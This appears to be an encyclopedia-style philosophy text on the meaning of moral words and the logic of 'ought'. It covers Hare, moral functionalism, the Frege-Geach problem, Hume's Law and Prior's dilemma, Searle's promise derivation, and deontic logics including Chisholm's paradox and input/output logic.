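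Both complaints seem fair, because they apply to different versions of the idea. If universality only rules out exceptions for particular people, it is a plausible claim about the word "ought", but it doesn't settle who gets the space. The cyclist could hold, even on days when he is driving, that whoever arrives first may stay, and that principle is universal. To exclude it, Hare has to add that only the strength of people's preferences matters, which a believer in "first come, first served" denies.

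Hare thought his additional premises were true by the meaning of "ought" and "I". Sobel doubts this in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, defends Hare on a different foundation because of what he calls the "shmoralising" objection. If universality were only a feature of our moral words, someone could shmoralise instead of moralising, using slightly different words that lacked it. Elstein tries to answer this by arguing, following Kant, that universality is a condition of being an agent at all. If he succeeds, the requirement binds everyone who acts, but no longer because of what "ought" means.

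### Moral functionalism

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit put moral content into the meaning of moral words openly. In their theory, which they first published in the 1990s, a moral word gets its meaning from its place in "folk morality", the network of beliefs that ordinary people have about right and wrong. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide the network into three kinds of clause:

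- Input clauses go from a nonmoral description to a moral one. Killing is typically wrong.
- Internal clauses connect moral terms with each other. The best act available is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Parents who teach a child the word "wrong" point to examples, show her how to reason about them, and make clear what they expect of someone who has judged an act to be wrong.

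To see how the network could define a word, take a folk morality with only three clauses:

1. Keeping a promise is typically right, and hurting someone for fun is typically wrong.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. People tend to do what they believe is right and to avoid what they believe is wrong.

Now replace "right" with the variable x₁ and "wrong" with x₂:

1. Keeping a promise typically has x₁, and hurting someone for fun typically has x₂.
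2. No act has both x₁ and x₂.
3. People tend to do what they believe has x₁ and to avoid what they believe has x₂.

If T(x₁, x₂) is short for these three lines, Jackson and Pettit's definition becomes:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁)(∃x₂)[y has x₁ & T(x₁, x₂)]

In words, an act is right if and only if there are two properties that satisfy the three lines and the act has the first of them. No moral word appears after "if and only if". The definition specifies rightness by its role, much as we could specify a goalkeeper by what she may do on the pitch without naming her. Almost all philosophers accept that two acts alike in every nonmoral way can't differ morally, and the definition also explains why.

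Three clauses are far too few, though, because more than one pair of properties seems to fit them all. The first property could be "leaves people better off" and the second "leaves people worse off", or they could be "most of the community approves" and "most of the community disapproves". Marrying across a religious divide might leave people better off and still meet with general disapproval, so it would be right by the first pair and wrong by the second. A real folk morality has many more clauses and would exclude many more pairs, but whether it would leave exactly one is an open question.

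Jackson and Pettit's main argument for the theory comes from the way people argue about utilitarianism. Critics object that it would sometimes have us punish the innocent, which concerns an input clause; that it never lets anyone do less than the best, which concerns an internal clause; and that nobody could live up to it, which concerns an output clause. Jackson and Pettit say that if utilitarians could convince us on all these points, there would be nothing left to argue about. They conclude that the clauses give moral words their meaning.

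This is some evidence for the theory, but an argument can also end because people agree about something other than what a word means. Doctors who agreed on every symptom, cause and treatment of gout would have nothing left to dispute about it, but most of what they agreed on wouldn't be part of what "gout" means.

### The Frege-Geach problem

For Jackson and Pettit, "right" picks out a property, so it can go anywhere in a sentence that "round" can. Hare's theory has more trouble here, as do all theories on which moral sentences express commands or attitudes and don't describe anything. Peter Geach raised the difficulty in 1965, using a point from the logician Gottlob Frege. Warren (2015), in *Moral inferentialism and the Frege-Geach problem*, gives the standard example:

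1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong too.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who asserts line 2 condemns lying, but someone who asserts only line 1 doesn't, and might even think lying is fine. So if "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the condemnation it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in line 2 and something else (or nothing) in line 1. The argument would then be invalid, like one that uses "bank" for a river bank in one premise and for a lender in the next. But the argument is obviously valid. The same difficulty arises for "Is lying wrong?" and "Lying isn't wrong", since neither condemns anything.

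Hare answered that a conditional like line 1 is a kind of ticket rather than a statement. It entitles anyone who accepts the first part to infer the second. This explains why the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is a good one, but not how people can argue, as they plainly do, about whether line 1 is true.

Expressivists, who hold that moral claims get their meaning from the attitudes they express, usually answer that a person who has the attitudes behind lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 has inconsistent attitudes. But it is hard to say what the inconsistency is, even in simple cases. "Ann ought to return the book" and "Ann ought not to return the book" express approval of opposite things. "It's not the case that Ann ought to return the book" also contradicts the first claim, but it doesn't express approval of her keeping the book. It seems to express tolerance of her keeping it, and expressivists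 then have to explain why that is logically inconsistent with approval of her returning it.

### Rules for entering, using and leaving "ought"

Warren thinks the expressivists went wrong by looking for the meaning of "ought" in states of mind. As an inferentialist, he explains a word's meaning by the rules for inferring sentences that contain it and for drawing inferences from them. Like Hare, he wants an account that doesn't need moral facts for moral words to describe, but his rules are close to Jackson and Pettit's clauses.

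| Stage | Warren's rule |
|---|---|
| Entering | A speaker who is disposed to approve of someone's doing an act, and to disapprove of or punish their not doing it, may say that they ought to do it. The force of these attitudes must not depend on anyone's particular desires. |
| Using | An act is permissible if and only if it is not the case that one ought not to do it. |
| Leaving | If a speaker says that one ought to do an act, we may infer that she favours doing it, perhaps enough to be motivated to do it, and that she approves of people who do. |
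| Leaving | We may also infer that she is against not doing it, and perhaps that she would feel guilty about failing to or would punish others who failed. |

The entry rule is defeasible, so a speaker may have to withdraw her claim when she learns more. Warren also considers adding an entry rule with moral content. If a speaker recognises that an act is killing for recreation, breaking a promise for convenience or humiliating someone for pleasure, she may say that, other things being equal, one ought not to do it. A matching exit rule would let us infer from "one ought to do this" that the act is none of these things. According to Warren, the rules take this form because people use moral talk to coordinate their behaviour, and to do that they need one word for putting pressure on people and another, "permissible", for removing it.

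Warren applies the rules to this argument: "If he cheated, he ought to be punished; he cheated; so he ought to be punished." Someone who asserts the conclusion is ready to punish the cheat, unlike someone who asserts only the first premise. Warren compares "ought" to a pawn in chess. A piece is a pawn because of the rules that govern it, including the rule that it captures diagonally, and it is still a pawn when there is nothing to capture. In the same way, "ought" keeps its rules, and therefore its meaning, inside an "if" clause. The argument is valid because of the rules for "if", which are the same whatever the subject.

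This is a reasonable answer to the charge that "ought" changes its meaning. But if the argument's validity comes entirely from "if", then "ought" contributes nothing to it, and the argument is valid in the same way as one about the weather. Anything "ought" does contribute must come from its entry and exit rules. The entry rule based on attitudes is very permissive. It allows a person who is disposed to disapprove of left-handedness, and to punish it regardless of what anyone wants, to say that people ought not to be left-handed. Warren would answer that others can challenge this person, who loses the entitlement to the claim if she can't defend it. That seems right, but whether she keeps her entitlement then depends on what counts as a defence, which the rule about attitudes doesn't specify.

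### "Murder" and "cruel"

The approach looks more promising for words that both describe and condemn an act. In *Moral Notions* (2004, first published in 1967), Kovesi discusses the word "murder". People can commit murder with a knife, with poison or by pushing someone over a cliff, and nobody could list every way. In Kovesi's view, these acts are all murder because someone intentionally takes an innocent person's life for personal gain or satisfaction. He compares murder to tables, which come in all shapes and materials. We recognise a new table because we know what people need tables for, and we recognise a new kind of murder because we know why people need the word. In her foreword, Philippa Foot says that those needs include finding fault and deciding what to do.

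It is hard to imagine someone who understands the word "murder" saying "it was murder, and there was nothing wrong with it". A hired killer may know exactly which killings are murders, but most hired killers would presumably admit that murder is wrong and do it anyway. They reject only the step from judging an act wrong to not doing it. People who admire an assassin tend to look for another word, such as "execution", which suggests they feel that calling the killing murder would commit them to calling it wrong, and want to avoid that.

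This doesn't make the word very useful for settling arguments. Suppose someone argues that mercy killing is murder, that murder is wrong, and that mercy killing is therefore wrong. If "murder" means intentionally killing an innocent person, the first premise is true, but anyone who defends mercy killing will deny the second. If it means killing someone wrongfully, nobody can deny the second premise, but the first assumes the conclusion. By Kovesi's definition, mercy killing isn't murder, because the killer doesn't act for personal gain or satisfaction. Hare kept evaluative words out of the factual premise to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

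The inference from "cruel" is weaker. A person can fully understand the word, call a practical joke cruel, and still think the joke was justified, perhaps because the victim was a bully who needed to find out what it felt like. But she can't easily say that the joke was cruel and that this didn't count against it at all. So if "cruel" licenses a moral inference, it licenses only the conclusion that something about the act was bad, and other facts can outweigh that.

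### Understanding a rule without accepting it

Some people understand a word of this kind but reject even the weak inference. An atheist can know which remarks count as blasphemy and see nothing bad about them. Timothy Williamson makes a similar objection to inferentialism in general. His main complaint, as Warren reports it, is that someone can use a concept competently without being ready to make the inferences it is supposed to license. For example, a logician who came to doubt a standard rule for "if" would still understand the word.

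The objection works against versions of inferentialism that base meaning on the inferences people actually make or are disposed to make. Normativists base it on the inferences people *ought* to make, and Warren notes that Williamson exempts them from the objection. For a normativist, someone who refuses an inference breaks a rule, but the rule still exists, just as chess still has rules when a player makes an illegal move. This reply uses an "ought" to explain what "ought" means, which would be circular if it were the moral "ought". But it could be a non-moral one, like the "ought" in "this word ought to have a double 's'".

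It's still unclear how much of morality the reply can support. The atheist could say he avoids the word "blasphemy" because its rule leads from the word to condemnation. Someone indifferent to animals could avoid "cruel" for the same reason. The rule would commit anyone who calls bear-baiting cruel to counting that against it, but it wouldn't commit anyone who watches a bear suffer to using the word. The shmoraliser Elstein worried about can avoid Hare's "ought" in the same way.

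### The same word with different rules

More often, people keep the word and disagree about the rules. One person thinks killing is always wrong except in self-defence and another doesn't, but both use the word "wrong". If rules like this give the word its meaning, they may be talking past each other, as Yancy and Zaire may have been when they argued about a fair division of the pie.

One natural response is that "wrong" keeps its meaning while people argue about what is wrong. Jackson and Pettit ask what could keep the meaning the same, if not the clauses. An intention to mean what others mean isn't enough, because people can fail to do what they intend. It isn't necessary either, since a Croatian who says "moralno dobro" and an English speaker who says "morally good" may mean the same thing without ever having heard each other's language. Jackson and Pettit compare "wrong" with "poisonous".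 People can disagree about which substances are poisonous only because they agree on what it takes to be poisonous.

Jackson and Pettit hope that moral argument will eventually bring people to agree on most of the important clauses. Moral words would then get their meaning from the resulting morality, which they call mature folk morality. But they accept that people may instead end up with several consistent moralities that have a lot in common, in which case some apparent moral disagreements would be only about words. They regard this as a real drawback, but add that every theory of moral language faces the same risk, because whether two people mean the same thing by a word is always an empirical question.

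Hare's theory reduces the risk. In *Prescriptivism*, Hare (1998) says that the descriptive part of a moral word's meaning varies between people and cultures, while the prescriptive part stays constant. Two people with different standards for "wrong" therefore still disagree, because one forbids what the other allows. Warren's rules about attitudes have the same advantage, as long as he leaves out the optional rule about promises and humiliation. If he includes it, anyone who sees nothing wrong with breaking a promise for convenience is misusing "ought" or using a different word.

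If a theory builds a rule about promises into the meaning of "ought", Ann's promise supports the conclusion that she ought to return the book, and no separate moral premise is needed. But the theory then gives us less to say to someone who rejects the rule, beyond that he doesn't know what "ought" means. He and someone who accepts the rule can disagree about promises if the theory leaves the rule out, although they then need another way to settle who is right.

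## Whether an ought can follow from facts alone

David Hume's best-known remark about ethics seems to rule out inferring from Ann's promise alone that she ought to return the book. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is or is not the case, such as claims about God's existence or human affairs, and then switch without warning to claims about what ought or ought not to be. He wanted them to explain the switch, because he found it "altogether inconceivable" how the new relation could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Readers disagree about whether he thought the step was impossible or only wanted an argument for it. Philosophers call the stronger claim, that factual premises never entail an ought statement, "Hume's Law".

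Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes Hume to be making a general point about deduction, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. "I ought to do this" doesn't follow from "God commands me to do this" without the added premise that people ought to do what God commands. Hume probably had syllogistic logic in mind, and every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism also appears in a premise, so no valid syllogism can introduce "ought" for the first time in its conclusion. Modern logic allows valid arguments that do, and the logician Arthur Prior, who had defended Hume's Law in 1949, used some of them to attack it in 1960.

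### Prior's dilemma

Let F be the factual statement "tea-drinking is common in England", and let O be the ought statement "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". (Prior was a New Zealander.) The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "it is not the case that". Both of these arguments are valid:

- F, so F ∨ O.
- F ∨ O and ¬F, so O.

An "or" statement is true if either half is true, so F implies F ∨ O. If an "or" statement is true but one half is false, the other half must be true.

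If F ∨ O is an ought statement, the argument from F to F ∨ O goes from a fact to an ought. If it isn't, the argument from F ∨ O and ¬F to O starts with two statements that aren't oughts and ends with one that is. Hume's Law seems to fail either way.

Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior's dilemma works only if every statement is either moral or nonmoral, so we could avoid it by putting F ∨ O in a third class of mixed statements. But that class would also include "if Ann promised, she ought to return the book", which in elementary logic is equivalent to "either Ann didn't promise or she ought to return the book". A version of Hume's Law that covered only pure oughts therefore wouldn't settle whether facts alone could establish a moral rule, which is what we most want to know.

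Prior's arguments still look like a trick, and nobody could use them to find out what to do. Someone who believes F ∨ O only because she believes F loses her reason for believing it when she learns ¬F, so she can't go on to infer O. Karmo built a defence of Hume's Law on a similar idea in 1988. As *A Farewell to Fragility* (Humberstone 2024) explains, Karmo let the facts determine whether a statement is moral. If the English drink a lot of tea, F ∨ O is true whatever the right moral standard is, so it is nonmoral. If they don't, its truth depends on O, so it is moral. Each of Prior's arguments then goes from facts to an ought only when one of its premises is false, so no sound argument does. The logician Gillian Russell objects that whether a statement is moral should depend on its meaning. It is odd for the status of F ∨ O to depend on how much tea people drink.

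### Oughts that anything could replace

Pigden's own defence starts from the observation that F also entails "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", even though F has nothing to do with hedgehogs. He says a term occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument stays valid when we replace the term throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type. He proves that in standard logic, a term that doesn't appear in the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion. This is because premises without the term don't limit how we interpret it, and a valid argument has to work on every interpretation, including one on which "ought to be shot" means what "are hedgehogs" means.

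The proof also covers a less obvious example of Prior's. From the fact that undertakers are church officers, it follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. The inference is equally valid with any other predicate in place of "ought to be reverent", such as "are hedgehogs", even though its conclusion seems to be about undertakers' duties.

The proof doesn't apply to logical words such as "or", whose meaning logic holds fixed, and deontic logic treats "ought" as one of them. Pigden replies that "ought" has no logic of its own. For example, most deontic logics rule out impossible obligations, but Martin Luther seems to have believed in them. He held that God necessarily foreknows everything people do, which implies that sinners can't act otherwise, although they ought to. Luther may have been wrong, but Pigden thinks it absurd to say that he contradicted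 himself.

Gerhard Schurz (1997) accepted deontic logic and proved that if a valid argument has no "ought" in its premises but has one in its conclusion, we can replace whatever the conclusion says ought to happen with anything else, and the argument stays valid. Pigden (2025), in a review of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, illustrates this with Prior's example, whose conclusion could just as well be that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered. Schurz's result doesn't extend to logics with "bridging principles", which connect facts with oughts, such as the principle that people ought to do only what they can do.

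### Changing the standard and keeping the facts

*Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010) points out that Prior's trick also works against principles that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principle that statements about the past never entail statements about the future. "It rained yesterday" entails "it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow". That second statement, together with "it did not rain yesterday", entails "it will rain tomorrow". Nobody concludes from this that we can deduce the future from the past, so perhaps we shouldn't give up Hume's Law so quickly either.

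Their approach keeps the facts the same and changes the moral standard. Ann has promised to return the book in two possible situations. In one she returns it, and in the other she keeps it. A moral standard picks out some situations as ideal, and "Ann ought to return the book" is true if she returns it in all the ideal ones. She therefore ought to return it if only the first situation is ideal, but ought to keep it if the standard changes so that only the second is. The premise "Ann promised" is true on both standards, but the conclusion "Ann ought to return the book" is false on the second, so the argument is invalid.

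Restall and Russell used models that each consist of a set of possible situations, one of them actual, and a standard. They called a statement descriptive if changing the standard never makes it go from true to false, and normative if, in every model where it is true, some change of standard makes it false. They proved that no consistent set of descriptive statements entails a normative one. F ∨ O is neither descriptive nor normative on these definitions, and Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected that the theorem therefore does not cover the conditional statements that people would use to get from facts to oughts.

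Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2021), and again in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), broadened the definition. A statement is now normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and a change of standard makes it false. This brings in F ∨ O and most moral rules. Her new theorem has an exception:

Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however the normative standard changes.

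To prove this, suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and changing the standard makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. The argument can therefore have true premises and a false conclusion, which makes it invalid.

The argument from F to F ∨ O falls under the exception, because no standard can make F ∨ O false while F is true. The argument from F ∨ O and ¬F to O doesn't have descriptive premises, because whether both are true depends on the standard. The exception also covers an argument Mavrodes published in 1964. If people ought to do something only when they can do it, and Ann can't return the book because it has burned, then it isn't true that she ought to return it. No standard can pick out a situation in which she returns it as ideal, because no such situation is possible.

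Russell's exception is very wide because keeping the same standard counts as one of the "changes", so the exception applies whenever the argument is valid. This makes the theorem close to the tautology that facts don't entail an ought unless they do. According to Humberstone, Russell answers the charge of triviality by saying that Hume's Law was always an intuitive principle, so a simple theorem suits it. The theorem does at least show that any ought statement that follows from facts alone is true on every moral standard the logic allows. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both accept such a statement, so it can't help us choose between their views.

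Pigden adds that none of these proofs supports the view that moral claims can't be true or false. Statements about the past don't entail statements about the future either, but nobody concludes from this that statements about the future can't be true or false. He also argues that Hume's Law holds even if acts that are alike in every nonmoral way can't differ morally. The nonmoral facts may then make it necessary that an act is wrong, but the statement connecting those facts to the act's wrongness still isn't a truth of logic.

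### From moral premises to facts

Mavrodes reversed an inference from an ought to a fact: if "she ought to" entails "she can", then "she can't" entails "it is not the case that she ought to". Inferences from oughts to facts seem logically harmless, but they can be very strange. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, imagine a student called Smart Alec who has come to accept two moral principles and draws a conclusion from them:

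1. Doing what maximises utility is never wrong.
2. Killing an innocent child is always wrong.
3. So killing an innocent child never maximises utility.

"Utility" here means the total good done to everyone. The argument is valid, and Alec has some reason to believe each premise. But he seems to have learned something about the consequences of killings without investigating any.

Alex Barber suggested that people reject such arguments because, without realising it, they don't believe in objective moral truths. Basl and Coons reply that people who thought this way would object to Alec's premises as well as his inference. They would also have trouble explaining why someone who was certain of both premises should accept the conclusion.

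Barber's other suggestion was that the moral premises in these arguments already depend on the facts in question. For example, if we may eat fish only because they don't suffer, it would be circular to use the premise that we may eat them to show that they don't suffer. This seems right about the fish, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Alec's argument, because both of his premises are general principles.

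Basl and Coons ask whether Alec thinks his principles are true whatever the facts are. If he does, he should give up one of them, because together they entail that killing an innocent child *couldn't* maximise utility, and it could, for instance if it were the only way to stop a bomb in a crowded stadium. If he doesn't, either one of his premises is false or he is relying on factual assumptions that already entail his conclusion.

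We can also reverse Alec's argument. If even one killing of an innocent child has maximised utility, his two principles can't both be true. A fact then entails something about morality, but this entailment falls under Russell's exception. On any standard, that killing was either wrong or not wrong, so one of the principles is false, but we can't infer which one from the fact alone.

### Searle's promise

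The examples so far give no positive duty to anyone in particular. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to derive one from a promise. Jones tells Smith that he promises to pay him five dollars, and Searle gets from there to "Jones ought to pay" in four steps:

| Line | Statement | What Searle adds to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Nothing; this is where he starts. |
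| 2 | Jones promised to pay Smith. | In the right conditions, saying those words is making that promise, and the conditions were right. |
| 3 | Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation. |
| 4 | Jones is under an obligation to pay. | People who place themselves under an obligation are under one, other things being equal, and other things are equal. |
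| 5 | Jones ought to pay. | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal, and other things are equal. |

The right conditions include that both men speak English and that Jones is serious, not acting in a play or under hypnosis. Searle says everything he adds is an empirical fact, a fact about how people use words, or a tautology (a statement true by meaning or logic alone).

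"Other things are equal" looks like a moral judgement, since somebody has to decide whether anything outweighs the promise. Searle answers that if nobody can actually give a reason against paying, there is nothing to decide. He could also move the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". That reply seems good enough, because the conclusion is still an ought statement.

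Critics have objected to different parts of the derivation. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive ‘ought’ from ‘is’*, examine the steps from line 3 to line 4 and from line 4 to line 5. Sikora (1975) objects to the step from line 1 to line 2. He grants that anyone who has promised has at least an obligation that other considerations can outweigh, but denies that facts alone can establish that someone has promised. A third objection is that the derivation relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle thinks this principle is as empty as "triangles have three sides". He accepts that we can ask whether to have the institution of promising at all, but says that this question is about the institution itself, while his derivation takes place inside it.

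The argument seems to depend on a moral premise about promising, and which step needs it depends on what "promise" means. If promising is just saying certain words seriously, line 2 follows from the facts, but we need a moral premise to reach line 3. If promising means creating a real obligation, line 3 follows from line 2, but we need a moral premise to reach line 2.

A society of duellists might use the word "challenge" for an act that by definition obliges someone to fight, and apply it whenever one gentleman throws down a glove in front of another. If someone threw down a glove in front of Ben, steps just like Searle's would lead to the conclusion that Ben ought to fight. Most of us would say only that the duellists think he ought to.

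Searle considered a similar objection, that an anthropologist could go through his derivation and mean only that Jones ought to pay "according to them". He replied that this reading is optional and that the derivation is valid if read literally. But the argument about Ben is just as valid if read literally. Searle's is more convincing because we already hold the moral view that promises create obligations and challenges to duels don't.

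### A rule that is true by meaning alone

If moral words are steps of inference, a mind can infer from Ann's promise that she ought to keep it, using a rule instead of a moral premise. This doesn't refute Hume's Law, because the rule is itself moral content. A mind whose rule was that people ought to do whatever they have dreamed of doing would draw different conclusions from the same facts, and logic doesn't favour either rule.

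If the promise rule is true by meaning alone, however, Russell's models would exclude every standard on which people may break promises for no reason. "Other things being equal, Ann ought to return the book" would then be true on every remaining standard, so the facts would entail it and it would fall under Russell's exception. As Pigden says, Hume could be right that logic alone never leads from facts to an ought, even if moral words had nonmoral definitions. Anyone who wanted to derive an ought would add the definition as a premise, so Hume's Law would be true but would matter much less.

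Pigden doesn't think there are any such definitions. He relies on G. E. Moore's argument that, whatever nonmoral description someone offers as the meaning of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. The argument isn't conclusive, because a correct definition might be so complicated that people who use the word perfectly well wouldn't recognise it. The definition that moral functionalists propose would be that complicated.

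Someone can also stipulate a definition of morality. Hull (1997), in *How to Derive Morality from Hume's Maxim*, defines it as a universally valid way of determining how much weight different people's preferences have. He describes this as an innocent-seeming assumption and derives a complete theory of right and wrong from it. But anyone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever people prefer will reject the definition, so the moral disagreement becomes a disagreement about how to define a word. Pigden would say that conclusions reached this way aren't really moral, because "moral" no longer has its usual meaning in them.

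A rule that limits the possible interpretations of "ought" supports the same conclusions as a premise that states the limit. Pigden prefers to state such principles as premises, so that people can see the principles are open to debate.

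## Logics of obligation and the problem of exceptions

If moral thinking is a kind of derivation, somebody should be able to write down its rules. Deontic logicians have worked on this steadily since 1951, but there was already a doubt about whether such rules could exist. In the 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen drew attention to arguments like this one:

1. Return everything you have borrowed.
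2. You have borrowed this book.
3. So return this book.

The argument seems valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are commands, which are neither true nor false. Jørgensen's dilemma is that either the argument isn't valid, or validity is about something other than truth. Smart's definition accepts the second option by replacing truth with obedience.

Many logicians prefer to separate a norm from a statement about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an official who says "you may park here for one hour" can thereby create a permission, while a passer-by who says the same thing only reports one, and may be wrong. Logic can then deal with the reports. But this leaves open how a set of norms makes a report true. For example, if a town's rules require one thing and also require another, we still need to explain whether they require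 both together, and why.

### Duties as what happens in acceptable worlds

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, is a tidied version of one that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds to ordinary logic a symbol O, for "it is obligatory that", with two axioms and a rule (the arrow means "if … then"):

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, its second half is too.
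- Op → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite isn't.
- If logic alone proves p, then Op.

An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permissible if it isn't forbidden.

Logicians interpret O using something much like Restall and Russell's ideal situations. Some of the ways the world could be are acceptable, and Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world. The second axiom holds because there must be at least one acceptable world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it.

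We can also define the acceptable worlds as those at the top of a complete and transitive ranking of all possible worlds, provided at least one world is at the top. The resulting logic has the same theorems. A utility function on worlds and a list of duties can therefore be compatible, because the duties could describe what the highest-scoring worlds have in common. But we couldn't recover the utility function from the duties, because they don't specify how the worlds below the top are ordered.

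The rule makes every logical truth obligatory, including that it either rains or doesn't. "Nothing is obligatory" can therefore never be true, even of a time before rational beings existed. Few logicians defend this result, but most put up with it because it keeps the system simple.

### The letter and the neighbours

The same rule leads to a puzzle that Alf Ross, another Dane, published in 1941. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn it". The proof takes three lines:

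1. m → (m ∨ b), which logic alone proves.
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)), from line 1 by the rule.
3. Om → O(m ∨ b), from line 2 by the first axiom.

So if you ought to mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. Williams rejected this inference when Hare defended it for commands. If O is about acceptable worlds, the inference is harmless, because you mail the letter in all of them and therefore mail it or burn it in all of them. Defenders of the inference add that the conclusion sounds wrong only because nobody who knew you ought to mail the letter would say something weaker. Still, on this view, a person who burns the letter has done one of the things she ought to do, namely mail it or burn it.

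That defence doesn't help with a case Prior described in 1958. A thief has robbed Smith, and Jones ought to help Smith. "Jones helps Smith, whom a thief has robbed" implies "a thief has robbed Smith", so by the reasoning in Ross's puzzle it ought to be the case that a thief has robbed Smith, which is false and not merely odd-sounding.

One remedy is to deny that whatever follows from an obligatory thing is itself obligatory. But we use that principle all the time. For example, if the law forbids driving faster than fifty miles an hour, we conclude that drivers ought not to go faster than a hundred (Nair and Horty 2014, *The Logic of Reasons*). The other remedy is to say that Jones has a conditional duty to help Smith *if* a thief has robbed him. This seems right, but standard deontic logic handles conditional duties worst.

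Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences:

| | Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | Og |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | He doesn't go. | ¬g |

Lines 1 and 2 imply Ot by the first axiom, so Jones ought to tell them. Lines 3 and 4 imply O¬t by ordinary logic, so he ought not to tell them. Under the second axiom, these can't both be true. But the story is consistent, and situations like it happen every day.

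The "ought" comes before the whole conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Giving the two lines the same form makes one of them redundant. If we rewrite line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone. So does O(¬g → t), which means that the rewritten line 3 no longer expresses a duty to keep quiet if Jones doesn't go. If we rewrite line 2 as g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, as does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn the neighbours' house down". Hardly anyone now thinks that standard deontic logic can express line 3.

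The clash arises because two natural patterns of inference give opposite results. Factual detachment lets us infer "q ought to be the case" from "if p, then q ought to be the case" and the fact that p. Deontic detachment lets us infer the same conclusion from the same conditional and "p ought to be the case". Most logicians have restricted one or the other.

A 1984 example from James Forrester poses a problem for unrestricted factual detachment. In the example, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, which is hard to accept while he could still choose not to kill her.

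The other camp returns to the ranking of worlds. In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed that "if p, it ought to be that q" is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Suppose the utilities are 3 if Jones goes and tells, 2 if he goes without telling, 1 if he stays at home and keeps quiet, and 0 if he stays at home but says he is coming. All four of Chisholm's sentences are then true together, because Jones goes and tells in the best world and keeps quiet in the better of the two worlds where he stays at home. Conditional duties also reveal much more of the ranking than plain duties, because each one depends on the best worlds in a limited set.

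On this account, though, the fact that Jones isn't going doesn't imply that he ought not to tell the neighbours he is coming, so he can't use line 3 to work out what to do. Many who hold this view therefore allow factual detachment once the fact is settled. That seems right. While Jones can still catch the last train, he ought to go and to tell the neighbours he is coming. Once the train has left, he ought not to tell them that.

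Where the "ought" goes also matters outside Chisholm's puzzle. In *Formal Ethics* (1996), the American philosopher Harry Gensler sets out four axioms: be consistent, practise what you preach, judge similar cases alike, and take the necessary means to your ends. He states them as bans on combinations rather than as conditionals. The last axiom, for example, forbids combining the desire to win an election, the belief that winning requires cheating, and the failure to cheat. A candidate can comply by giving up on winning. "If you want to win the election and can only win by cheating, then cheat" would be a terrible axiom because it would require the candidate to cheat. Most moral theories can accept axioms like Gensler's, but for the same reason the axioms leave most moral questions open.

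### Moral rules as pairs

Standard deontic logic treats "if Ann promised, she ought to return the book" as a sentence that is true or false. *Input/output logics* (2000), by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, instead treats a moral rule as a pair (a, x), where a describes the circumstances and x is what ought to happen in them. A pair isn't a sentence, so it can't be true or false, and Jørgensen's dilemma doesn't arise. Their later paper *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) describes a set of such pairs as a "transformation device" and logic as its "secretarial assistant", which prepares the facts that go in and works out the consequences of what comes out.

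Here are two rules for Ann:

- (Ann promised to return the book, Ann returns the book)
- (Ann returns the book, Ann tells the lender when she is coming)

If G is the set of rules, A is the set of known facts, and Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A, the simplest output operation is:

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

We work from the inside outwards. The only fact is that Ann promised to return the book.

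1. Cn(A) adds whatever follows from the facts. This includes "Ann promised to return the book or it is raining", but not that she returns it.
2. G looks for rules whose first half is in that list and collects their second halves. Only the first rule qualifies, so G returns "Ann returns the book".
3. The outer Cn adds whatever follows from that.

Ann therefore ought to return the book. The output correctly excludes "Ann promised", because no rule required her to promise. It does include "Ann returns the book or burns it", so Ross's inference is still valid.

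The second rule did not apply because its condition must be a fact, and so far Ann only *ought* to return the book. A stronger operation feeds the output back in as input, which yields the further obligation to tell the lender when she is coming. This amounts to deontic detachment, while the simplest operation uses only factual detachment. Other versions allow reasoning by cases. If a promise and a debt would each require Ann to pay ten pounds, and she remembers only that she made the promise or owes the debt, it follows in these versions that she ought to pay.

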